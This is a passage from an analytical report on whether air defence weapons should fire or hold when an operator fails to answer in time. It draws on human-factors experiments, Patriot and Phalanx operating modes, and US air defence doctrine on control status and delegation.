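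It is hard to imagine a commander defending a weapon that fires at random on one unanswered request in five, and it would save only 1 unit per timeout compared with always holding. Against an opponent this flexible, hold is close to the best a simple default can do. Real opponents are less flexible because they can't easily put an airliner where they want it. If provocations can make up at most a share g of the timed-out tracks, engage costs at most 20g per timeout, and hold costs at most 5. Engage is then the safer default against an opponent who knows the default if g is below a quarter.

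The defender can lower g by choosing rules that are hard to trigger falsely. A rule based on a radio identification signal is a poor choice, since an opponent may jam or imitate the signal. A rule that covers only objects moving at a kilometre a second or faster is much better, because no airliner can fly that fast. An opponent can still send fast decoys to waste the defender's interceptors. It can also slow its missiles down to avoid triggering the rule, but that gives the operators more time to answer.

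## Laboratory studies of approval and veto under short deadlines

The worked example of 100 referrals assumed that operators answered correctly and took equally long whichever default applied. Researchers have studied both assumptions, mostly with airline pilots, air traffic controllers and people supervising simulated drones. Their experiments measure whether people answer in time and whether those timely answers are correct.

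### Approving without noticing the problem

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested approval control on 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals, as it might if it told the pilot to descend steeply and slow down sharply. In others, the clearance was sound but the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

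The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation carried out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting its next action.

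Inexperience is a poor explanation, because these pilots already flew the aircraft professionally. The result is evidence against treating a timely "yes" as proof that a human has judged the target. An operator might approve a shot at one drone without realising that the system will apply the approval to the whole group. The pilots also had a conflict to find in every descent, whereas nearly all the requests an air defence crew sees may be sound, so the crew has less reason to look for a bad one.

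The same two researchers ran the survey of airline pilots, most of whom preferred management by consent because it gave them control. In the simulator, that control depended on pilots noticing what was wrong with a proposed action, and they were worst at this under time pressure. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that consent protects anyone in a nine-second engagement.

Careless approvals can make it pointless to ask a human. In the version of the worked example where 36 of the 40 timed-out targets are hostile, the 60 answered requests include 6 non-hostile targets. If operators approve all 60, approval control leads to 6 wrongful engagements (120) and 36 leakers (180), for a total penalty of 300. Firing at all 100 targets without asking would cause 10 wrongful engagements, for a penalty of 200. Approval control has the lower penalty only if operators catch all 6 non-hostile targets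 among the answered requests.

Veto control with the same careless operators gives a loss of 200, the same as not asking, and every non-hostile target they catch reduces the loss by 20. That favours veto, but only for this mix of targets. In the tied case, where 8 of the 10 non-hostile targets time out, approving everything also gives a loss of 200, so approval control does better than not asking if operators catch even one of the two non-hostile targets they see. The quality of the operators' answers doesn't change which default gives the lower loss, but it does affect whether waiting for a person is any better than not asking.

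### Too early or too late to step in

An operator has less to do under veto control, and can leave the machine alone until something looks wrong. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined how people cope with that role. Aviation planners had proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other. Air traffic controllers would step in only when the aircraft couldn't resolve a problem themselves, which would make them "managers by exception".

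Dekker and Woods showed four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot a static picture of a future radar screen. The controllers averaged nearly 14 years' experience. The researchers taught the group the proposed rules, then gave them an incident to resolve together. An aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic had lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment. It had just reported that it was starting to climb, and nobody could tell whether it would head for its home base or the nearest suitable airport.

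One controller wanted to take direct control of every incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would overload whoever did it and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. The group considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand, but a busy controller couldn't listen to all of them. They then considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream, but this might steer them into the ones behind. A general warning seemed useless when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots had a better view anyway.

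The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each pilot, and each decision affected the others. An early intervention had to cover many aircraft, because the controllers didn't yet know which were in danger, and it was hard to justify to pilots who saw no problem. By the time the controllers had good enough evidence, they had little time left to do anything useful. Dekker and Woods called this a double bind and argued that training could not remove it. An automatic alarm wouldn't remove it either, since someone has to set its threshold, and designers typically choose one that triggers the alarm too early or too late.

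A weapon operator with a veto has a simpler choice in one respect, because the only intervention is to stop the shot. The operator still has to decide when to do so. A veto in the first few seconds relies on a poor track, while waiting for a better one risks letting the veto period expire. An operator could avoid this problem by vetoing every engagement immediately and then approving the ones that look right, but this turns veto control back into approval control and loses the speed that was the reason for choosing a veto. During a mass attack, the operator also has to choose between stopping one launch and ordering the whole battery to hold.

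Dekker and Woods also doubted that exception managers would learn much from experience. A controller who intervenes early removes the problem and any evidence that it was real. After a close call, controllers intervene earlier, and after enough uneventful interventions they may start waiting longer again. Weapon crews could have similar difficulty learning from targets they destroy, because the wreckage of a small drone may not show whose it was.

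This was a discussion among six controllers with no hard time limit, so it can't show how often a veto would come too late. But the controllers did not agree on an intervention even without a deadline, which suggests that speed isn't the only difficulty.

### Four drones and a thirty-second veto

The experiment that most closely resembles a weapon with a timeout was run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a short paper by Cummings and Mitchell, describes it, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a report for Boeing by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), gives a fuller account. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and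 then completed two half-hour sessions. Easier sessions had 7 unexpected events, such as a new target or a drone that had to return to base, and harder ones had 13.

The researchers gave each participant one of four versions of the control screen, so only three people used each.

| Version | What the screen offered | If the operator did nothing at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | The drone held fire |
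| Passive | The same schedule as a coloured timeline | The drone held fire |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The drone held fire |
| Super active | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing | The drone fired |

In the first three versions, a drone that reached its target circled until the operator armed and fired its weapon. The operator had a 10-second arming period and then a 20-second firing period, after which the target was lost. In the super active version, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared with the name of the target, the action and a countdown. The time limits were therefore similar, but if the operator did not respond, the weapon fired only in the super active version.

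The super active group had the best average score, which combined targets correctly destroyed, follow-up damage checks and penalties for mistakes. In the harder session it scored significantly better than the active group (p = 0.032), but its score did not differ significantly from those of the manual and passive groups. These results give little support to the idea that firing by default improves performance, since two of the three groups whose drones held fire by default did about as well.

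The experiment also measured wrongful strikes. Operators occasionally received a red message, with a sound, that commanders had taken a target off the list. If a drone struck that target anyway, the researchers counted an error. Each participant nominally had two chances for error in the easier session and three in the harder one, or 60 across the experiment. Participants made eight errors, one in the easier session and seven in the harder one. The difference was significant (p = 0.034), so a heavier workload probably led to more strikes on the wrong targets.

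Mitchell and colleagues state in their report's opening summary that the veto version had more of these errors. Cummings and Mitchell likewise took the errors as evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency not to look for information that contradicts a computer's recommendation, and warned that veto control might not be acceptable for releasing weapons. The data provide only weak support for these conclusions. A test for a difference among the four versions gave p = 0.878, and the manual group also made more errors than the passive and active groups. Each version had nominally nine chances of an error in the harder session. If two versions were equally prone to error and produced three errors between them, all three would occur in the same version about one time in five.

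In the manual group, the weapon fired only if a person armed it and ordered the shot. These operators answered in time but still struck targets that their commanders had removed from the list. Requiring a deliberate action did not prevent these errors, because the message removing the target had arrived earlier in a different window. In the super active version, the countdown box named the target, but the operator still had to connect that name with the message. Displaying "removed from list" beside the target in that box might prevent more errors than changing the default.

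### Why the operators were silent

Mitchell and colleagues also recorded how long drones went without the attention they needed, and used the participants' mouse clicks, screenshots and observers' notes to work out why. They attributed the delay to *interaction* if the operator was already dealing with that drone, to *queueing* if the operator was busy with another drone and then turned to this one promptly, and to a *loss of situation awareness* if the operator hadn't realised that the drone needed anything.

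Loss of awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Queueing rose from 5% to 11%, and the remainder, roughly a third and then a sixth, was time spent dealing with the drone. The figures cover all kinds of delay, including drones that had strayed into dangerous areas, so they don't directly measure unanswered requests to fire. They are still some of the best available evidence on what an overloaded operator's silence means. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed the problem, and relatively little because they were considering what to do, so treating silence as consent or refusal would have been wrong for most of these delays.

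Total waiting time was lowest in the super active version, as expected, because a drone that fires by itself never waits for approval. This shows that veto control removes delays, but not that the operators supervised any better. Participants using that version seemed to understand the current situation best, perhaps because they had less to do. They were no better at predicting what would happen next, which is the kind of understanding a veto relies on.

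Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One person concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six. Ignoring some of the drones worked better here, but the comparison involves only two people. With a weapon, this strategy would cause timeouts to cluster, because a crew that stops watching one sector leaves every request from that sector to the default, including requests it could easily have answered.

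Participants could also take a *delaying action* by asking to postpone a strike. The chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the notice given in seconds. This chance was 12% for a request made one minute ahead, 49% for five minutes and 86% for 15 minutes. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to be approved. Each reply took five seconds, during which they could not make another request.

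People in the active group, who could see predicted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, asked for the most delays and performed worst. Under pressure they treated distant, uncertain problems as seriously as immediate ones, and they rearranged the schedule when they should have been dealing with drones that needed immediate attention. In the decision model, the harm from a delay was something like a missed slot or an exposed ship, but in this experiment much of the harm came from taking up the operator's attention. Jamming that starts automatically would avoid this, while a delaying action that the operator has to request, check and follow up may use most of the time it gains.

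### Careful answers arrive later

Researchers connected with the US Air Force have compared approval and veto more directly, though in tasks less like combat. Cummings and Mitchell describe two experiments by Ruff and colleagues, published in 2002 and 2004, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. Approval control had clear advantages over manual control, but the results for veto control were mixed. Approval gave the best performance and awareness in the earlier experiment, while the later one found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell objected that Ruff's team applied the same level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management, so it is hard to know which produced the effect.

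*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a later series of experiments for the Air Force Research Laboratory. In one experiment, participants planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking suggestions from a decision aid that sometimes made mistakes.

These participants checked the machine's proposals carefully rather than accepting whatever it proposed, which is what people fear operators will do. In a weapon engagement, though, such care would have made them more likely to time out. If checking a track takes 12 s and the window is 11 s, an operator who checks will miss the deadline, while one who glances at the screen and presses "approve" will meet it. Counting how many requests a crew answers in time would therefore reward the worse operator. If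 the default is to engage, the weapon fires whether the careful operator times out or the careless one approves. If the default is to hold, a timeout at least prevents the shot until somebody finishes checking, which may never happen.

ARI, an American policy group, cites a 2004 paper by Cummings for the claim that automation bias grows stronger as engagement times shrink. The other experiments are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more when they were hurried, and Ruff and Calhoun's participants were slower because they checked an imperfect aid. But the two studies used different tasks, participants and displays, so their results might differ for reasons that have little to do with time pressure.

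### Forgetting which mode applies

Ruff and Calhoun also described experiments in which people assigned each new job to a drone and then changed the drones' routes to fit. The experimenters set each of these two tasks to a low level of automation, which left many selections to the person, or a high level, which handled most steps automatically. People finished both tasks faster when the two levels matched than when they differed.

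Participants in that experiment reported a fairly low workload, so the team repeated it with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels of automation matched. The researchers saw further evidence of *mode errors*, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. They concluded that finely adjusting automation from task to task could cancel the benefit of having it.

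This is awkward for an otherwise sensible design. The expected-cost calculation suggests defaulting to engage for incoming rockets and to hold for aircraft that may have a crew, which would put veto control and approval control on the same console. An operator who has just let three rocket engagements proceed by doing nothing could easily forget that the next target, an aircraft, needs their approval.

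The experiments didn't involve weapons, and a difference in routing drones can't be used to estimate how often a crew would make such a mistake. Still, given the results, it would be unwise to choose the default for each type of target separately and assume that operators will remember them all. A screen that shows what will happen if the operator does nothing, such as "fires in 8 s" or "holds unless approved", would probably help. The countdown box in the MIT experiment did part of this, but some participants still struck the wrong target.

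### How many seconds a person needs

People who want to guarantee a human decision often look to research on drivers. An automated car may ask its driver to take over after several minutes of inattention, which resembles a request to an operator who has been watching a quiet screen. ARI, which proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, relies on a laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). ARI takes from this literature that people can't build even minimal awareness in less than about 3 seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, with diminishing returns after that.

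In the example of a drone approaching a base, the decision window is 7 s at a speed of about 93 m/s and 3 s at about 109 m/s. If ARI's figures applied to drones, this 17% increase in the drone's speed would cut an operator's time from nearly as much as they could use to too little to understand anything. A commander couldn't rely on the console's design to produce a useful answer throughout that range.

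There are several reasons to doubt that the figures for drivers apply to radar operators. A driver looks at a familiar kind of road and can see most of what they need to know, such as where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. A radar operator sees a symbol whose speed and heading may be obvious within two seconds. Telling whether it is a hostile drone or a friendly one may depend on a flight plan, a radio signal or a call to another unit, and looking at the symbol for longer won't supply these. An operator might therefore need less time than a driver to understand the picture and much more time to identify the target.

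A person who has understood a scene still has to decide and act, so the time people take to grasp a traffic situation is closer to a lower limit than to a sufficient time for a response. Drivers can also respond partially, such as by slowing down, while they work out what is happening. A weapon operator can do that only if the designers have provided a delaying action.

One of the Air Force experiments is closer to an operator's situation because it involved switching attention between drones. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display aid for changing from one drone's camera to another's. The display appeared to fly out to a high view of the area and back down to the new camera. The automatic version took 7.5 seconds. The researchers compared it with an instant switch and with a version in which the operator controlled the high view. The delay helped people make better decisions about where to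 point the new camera, and the researchers favoured letting the operator control part of it.

Taking a few seconds to review context can therefore improve an answer, at least for camera work. The slow drone in the example leaves a 30 s window, which gives a crew time for a 7.5 s transition. The drone flying at 100 m/s leaves 5 s, so the aid would still be running at the last possible launch. With only 5 s, a designer must accept a quick answer from someone who lacks context, because a well-informed one would come too late to use.

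### The default itself remains untested

None of these studies varied only the timeout default. The MIT experiment came closest, but its veto version also relieved participants of arming and firing, and its other versions differed in how they displayed the schedule. Its designers also left out level 5, approval control, because they considered it similar to the levels they included, although level 5's timeout default is the opposite of the veto version's.

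A direct test would be fairly simple. Two groups would judge the same targets on the same screen with the same deadline, differing only in whether the weapon fired or held when time ran out. The experimenters would also let operators finish answering after the deadline without telling them it had passed. This would show how operators would have answered with more time, and whether timed-out targets are more often friendly than the rest, which matters more to the choice of default than almost any other measurement.

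Such a test would need many more people. Suppose one design leads to wrongful strikes in 10% of the cases where they are possible and the other in 20%. Researchers would need about 200 such cases per design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At five cases per person, as in the MIT experiment, they would need 40 people per design instead of three, and somewhat more if some people are consistently worse than others.

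The calculations treated response times as a property of the operator, but the default may alter them in ways that are hard to predict. Someone who knows that the weapon will fire in eight seconds has a strong reason to look at the target immediately. The same person may also relax because the software will handle routine targets, as Cummings and Mitchell suspected of their participants. If urgency has the larger effect, answers under veto control would be faster and perhaps better than those used in the calculations, but if complacency does, the operator would miss the rare friendly aircraft that the veto is meant to protect.

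Even a good experiment would probably make operators look more responsive than they are in service. The participants at MIT had just finished their training, could win $50 for the best performance, and knew that something would happen within half an hour, whereas an air defence crew may wait weeks for anything to happen. However, professional crews train for much longer than two hours, and people concentrate harder when a missile is real than when it is simulated.

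## Defaults built into fielded weapons and military doctrine

Armies and navies chose defaults for their weapons decades ago, without an experiment of this kind to guide them. Most of these weapons have more than one default. An air defence crew can usually switch its system between holding fire and engaging, and the crew's orders limit what it may shoot at in either setting. An unanswered request can therefore lead to a launch one day but not the next, even with the same equipment.

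### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's default depends on whether it is in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with the system to describe how an engagement runs. The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, while the crew add what they know from other sources. The crew then judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use their weapons, allow an attack. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

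In semi-automatic mode, the interceptor launches only if a person approves, but after launch it continues unless someone aborts it. The option to abort helps only if new information arrives during the flight and someone is free to act on it.

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, a 2020 manual on air and missile defence that the Army has since replaced, distinguishes "hold fire" from "cease fire". After "hold fire", the crew must stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from hitting anything. After "cease fire", the crew stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles in flight continue, usually because another unit is attacking the same target. If an officer learns after launch that the target is friendly, ordering "cease fire" will not stop the missiles already heading for it.

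The manual also includes an "engage hold" order for Patriot and for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. The order blocks automatic engagement of one target while the battery stays in automatic mode. In principle, a crew could use it to make hold the default for a doubtful aircraft while engage remains the default for every other track. But its main purpose is to prevent a second shot at the same target, and it protects an aircraft only if someone picks out that aircraft before the system fires.

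An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly from the early 1970s. Once a human gave approval, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Its task was to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything on a missile's path would have been hostile. Engaging by default made sense under the expected-cost rule, because p was close to 1, the loss from a missile getting through was enormous and there was little else to hit by mistake.

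Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley called its engagement software "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or unclear situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army then upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. In Hawley's view, the Army became overconfident in automatic mode after that war and kept relying on it until 2003, when Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft. Automatic mode had fired by default all along, but the Army became more willing to use it after 1984.

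Hawley mainly criticizes the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence a single engagement. After the first shootdown in 2003, commanders improvised such a point by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This restored a default of holding fire, but it also made "bring your launchers to ready" an order to fire, even though it sounds like an order to prepare.

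### Does Patriot leave time to ask?

Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a human to approve each step. The available step times suggest that this depends on how many missiles arrive at once. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, gave rough figures totaling 50 to 100 s: 20 s to detect a launch, 10 to 60 s for the crew to verify it and identify the target, and 20 s to select a launcher and load data into the missile. He put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes, so even a slow crew would leave at least 80 s for the interceptor.

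On these figures, a crew could approve a shot at a single missile. If five missiles arrived together and the crew handled them one at a time, verification and identification alone would take between 50 seconds and 5 minutes. The figures also overstate the time available, because they count the missile's whole flight and a battery can reach it for only part of that. Hawley regards a mass missile attack as a clear case for high automation and warns that operators who distrust the system and interfere too much could be overwhelmed. Leaving the battery in automatic mode at other times is harder to justify.

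The method of fire also affects how long a crew can wait. Under "shoot-look-shoot", the crew fires one interceptor, checks the result and fires again if it missed, so the first shot has to be early. The 2020 manual allows a salvo of two interceptors almost at once if there is too little time for that. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of success, either method destroys 91% of targets, but shoot-look-shoot uses 1.3 interceptors on average and a salvo uses 2. A commander can therefore give the operator more time by using about 0.7 more interceptors per target on average. That may be expensive and reduces stocks, but it doesn't let more targets through as long as the battery has enough interceptors left.

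### Shorter windows at sea and on vehicles

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, also has a mode in which it selects and engages targets under human supervision. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Aegis and Patriot can both revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. But if a crew has 9 to 20 s, as the Carney's did, and needs 5 s to notice a problem and 5 s to change the mode, the change may come too late to stop the system from firing at the track that prompted it, so it would affect only later ones.

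Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a Navy ship's last defence against a missile. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, it detects fast incoming objects and shoots at them without human permission or input. There is little time to ask for permission. In round numbers, if such a gun can reach 1,500 m and must stop a missile flying at 300 m/s before it comes within 500 m of the ship, it has just over 3 s. Being the last layer of defence also favours engaging by default. The useful human decision comes earlier, when the crew decide whether to leave the gun in automatic mode.

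The US Army uses a version of the same gun on a trailer against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. *FM 3-01.44* (2022), the Army's manual on short-range air defence, describes the gun working alongside radars that predict where a mortar bomb will land and a network that warns the people there. If the warning gives people time to take cover, a bomb that gets through will do less harm, so the case for firing when a request for approval goes unanswered is weaker. If the bomb is going to land in an empty field, there may be no reason to fire at all, and the computer can determine that without human input. The manual also allows the system to warn people without intercepting the bomb.

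Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a vehicle, leave the least time for human approval. Scharre and Horowitz give the French Shark and the Russian Arena as examples. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m away at an average of 200 m/s arrives in half a second. Nobody can read a request in that time, let alone judge it, so a veto button would make no difference. The crew can only decide whether to switch the system on, for instance when their own infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

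Scharre and Horowitz class all these systems as having a human "on the loop", but the human's role varies greatly among them. An Aegis operator may be able to stop the first shot, while a Phalanx operator may only be able to stop the second. Scharre and Horowitz accept that operators may not be able to prevent the first inappropriate engagement, but stress that they can shut the system down afterwards. Operators are on the same ship, base or vehicle, so they can do this physically even if the software fails. A shutdown comes too late for the first aircraft engaged by mistake, but it limits the damage when many batteries or guns share one fault.

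The type of target does more to make these defaults acceptable. The defensive systems that Scharre and Horowitz describe protect crewed vehicles and bases and fire at missiles, rockets or aircraft, not at people on the ground. They mention one possible exception, a South Korean sentry robot. Some of their sources reported that it could engage people by itself under human supervision, while others said that a person must authorize each shot. Both reports could be correct if the robot has two modes, so knowing that a weapon can wait for approval is not enough to tell whether it does so when a particular army uses it.

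### Orders that come before the target

Air defence units also have standing orders about what they may engage, whatever the machine's mode. The most important is the weapons control status, which the area air defence commander or a delegated subordinate declares for a particular area and time. This commander is responsible for defending the airspace of a whole theatre. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual defines three statuses. Under *weapons hold*, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

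Leaving self-defence aside, a unit may fire without a further order in the following cases.

| Target | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unidentified | No | No | Yes |
| Identified as friendly | No | No | No |

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in the middle row. Switching from tight to free therefore amounts to deciding that the probability of an unidentified aircraft being an enemy exceeds the threshold. Read literally, weapons free would also allow a crew to fire on an airliner they had correctly identified as civilian, since it is not a friendly military aircraft. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual adds a reference to the law of armed conflict, which protects the airliner.

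The safety of weapons tight depends on what counts as hostile. The 2020 manual's examples include an aircraft that begins to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or isn't giving an appropriate friendly identification code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could meet the last criterion. Under a loose definition of "hostile", weapons tight can come close to weapons free. Ballistic missiles are an easier case because their flight path is distinctive, and the manual recommends basing the rules for them on it.

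A weapons control status gives permission to fire but doesn't by itself determine what happens at a timeout. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode under weapons free still holds fire if its operator doesn't respond. The status works as a pre-authorized rule only when a crew or machine acts on it. A crew can do so by firing without asking headquarters, and a machine by checking each track against the status's conditions, if engineers have programmed them in.

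The 2020 manual requires commanders at every level to take the action needed to defend their own troops and equipment from air attack, and treats this duty as part of all rules of engagement. On a strict reading, a battery under weapons hold could fire at a missile aimed at the battery but would need an order to fire at one aimed at a nearby town. In practice, higher commanders can narrow this exception. According to Hawley, the US Air Force, which controls when Patriot units fire, took away their authority to engage even in self-defence after the second shootdown of 2003, and similar restrictions remained in 2017. He objected that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Headquarters can therefore impose a default of holding fire on a battery whose operating mode engages by default.

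### Who may answer the request

The Army's 2020 manual describes three modes of control between a firing unit and its headquarters. Under centralized control, the unit must ask a higher headquarters to authorize each engagement. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only when necessary, to stop attacks on friendly aircraft or prevent two units from firing at the same target. The manual recommends centralized control to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft, and decentralized control to make it more likely that a unit engages hostile aircraft as soon as they come within range. In the third mode, autonomous operations, the unit works alone because it has lost contact with its headquarters.

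Under decentralized control, headquarters can veto a crew's engagement, but if it says nothing, the crew still have to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the weapon launches if no one intervenes. A unit can operate under both arrangements at once. If neither headquarters nor the crew responds to a track that the standing orders allow them to engage, a Patriot battery under decentralized control holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. An investigator who knows only that a unit was under "management by exception" can't tell which of these will happen.

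The commander can set a different level of control for each kind of target. For example, a battery might have the authority to engage ballistic missiles, while the authority to engage aircraft stays several levels higher. This is a practical way to apply the separate thresholds for rockets and crewed aircraft. Operators have less to remember than they would with a console that has several defaults, because they learn that they must ask before engaging aircraft.

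Central control is impractical for the shortest-range weapons. The 2020 manual exempts Avenger, a vehicle that carries Stinger missiles, and the Army's counter-rocket guns from the usual chain of authorization because small drones and rockets leave too little time. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual allows delegation of this authority down to the leader of a single team. U.S. Air Force doctrine says the area commander often delegates close-in defence of a site, including against small drones, and sets conditions on its use. If each headquarters took 10 s to pass on a request, a chain of three would use up the 30 s window for the slow drone in the earlier example.

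Delegation is usually better than a machine default when the delay comes from the chain of command, because a human still makes the decision but doesn't have to wait for approval. It can't help when the crew is too slow. It also passes the decision to someone with a narrower view. A team leader may see a drone clearly but not know that another unit launched it.

### When a battery loses contact

A firing unit begins autonomous operations when it loses voice, data link and tactical chat with its higher headquarters. "Autonomous" here describes a human commander acting without contact with a superior, not the machine's mode. The commander takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets under the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier directives. Under the U.S. Army's manual, the commander is answerable for "actions or inactions", so a decision to hold fire also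 needs a reason.

A battery cut off from higher headquarters keeps the same permissions, but a different person applies them. Under weapons hold, it can still fire only in self-defence. Under weapons tight, it can engage targets that meet the criteria for hostile, but it probably has less information to identify them. The authority to declare tracks hostile normally stays with the highest headquarters able to manage the battle, which can combine data from many sensors.

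As a result, whether a battery may fire can depend on why headquarters is silent. Suppose a battery under centralized control and weapons tight asks permission to engage a track that meets the criteria for hostile but isn't attacking the battery itself. The battery must hold fire if headquarters receives the request and doesn't answer, but its commander may fire if the enemy has cut every link. The rule is sensible because a headquarters that can still be reached can still refuse. But a battery with 30 s to act may need most of that time to establish that all three links are down.

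An opponent can exploit the difference by overloading headquarters so that batteries hold fire, or by cutting the links so that they are free to fire. Orders can also become outdated. A weapons-free status that was reasonable at noon, when the sky held only enemy aircraft, may be dangerous an hour later, and a cut-off battery won't receive the change. Commanders can limit this risk by setting a time at which each status reverts to a stricter one, though more attackers will get through if contact doesn't return.

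The Army's main precaution is to plan four methods of communication: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. If each failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But the failures aren't independent when one jammer can block every radio, which is why the 2020 manual advises that the backup methods shouldn't rely on the primary one. Adding a buried cable may do more than adding a fourth radio to keep a human able to answer an approval request.

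### Drones and the call to "act first"

Counter-drone defence is moving towards more automation, although its advocates do not always make clear what they want automated. In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the US Army Space and Missile Defense Command and the Joint Functional Component Command for Integrated Missile Defense, spoke at the Space and Missile Defense Symposium. Defense One wrote in its headline on his remarks that drone defences would need to "act first, ask later", and paraphrased him as saying that they must be trustworthy enough to work without involving a human.

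The article's quotes from Gainey are narrower. He wanted defences that could tell real threats from other objects, identify them reliably and then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability". He added: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." A system can select an interceptor and still wait for a human to approve the launch, which would be approval control. The quotes are good evidence that a senior commander wanted faster identification and weapon selection, but weak evidence that he wanted weapons to fire when a request times out. According to the article, he put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy.

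The US Marine Corps' MADIS is a counter-drone system with several ways to respond to a drone: a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm cannon. It also has a radar and cameras, and can fit on a vehicle or a ship's deck. In March 2025, the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy and a small hunter drone. The contract is evidence of what the Marines want to buy, but not of what MADIS does when its operator does not respond.

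A system with a jammer can default to something between holding fire and engaging. If the request times out, it could jam the drone and keep requesting approval. The threshold for jamming can be much lower than for firing a cannon near a town, because jamming a friendly drone by mistake might destroy the drone, whereas firing the cannon could kill someone. However, jamming works poorly against drones that don't depend on a radio link, and Gainey said that adversaries were adding autonomy to evade American defences. Jamming is therefore a good first step against cheap radio-controlled drones, but it may only use up time against the others.

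Recent orders have widened commanders' authority to act against drones within the United States. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes a memorandum of 8 December 2025 that replaced about ten older ones and gave commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the new guidance no longer limits defence to a base's fence line and counts unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat.

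The fence-line change lets commanders act further out, which leaves time for a second attempt. The change on surveillance is harder to combine with a default of engaging. Letting through a drone that is filming a base usually does less harm than letting through one carrying explosives, and near an American town the operator may be a hobbyist. Together, the two changes support letting local commanders decide quickly, but not firing at every drone over a base when a commander fails to answer.

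More of the people answering approval requests may also be non-specialists. The Army reissued its counter-drone manual in May 2025, and Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025) reported that the manual includes guidance on building counter-drone tasks into unit training. Hawley argued that an automated system is in effect fully automatic if its crew are poorly trained. If he is right, training affects the real default as much as the mode switch does.

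Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. A pilot usually steers the interceptor by video and can break off the attack until shortly before impact. If the link drops, an interceptor that relies on the pilot will probably miss, so its default is a crude form of hold. Adding a seeker that takes over near the target makes the interceptor resistant to jamming, but it also changes the default to engage. This is one of the easier cases in which to accept that default because neither aircraft carries a crew, provided that the interceptor can't mistake a helicopter for a drone and won't fall on a street.

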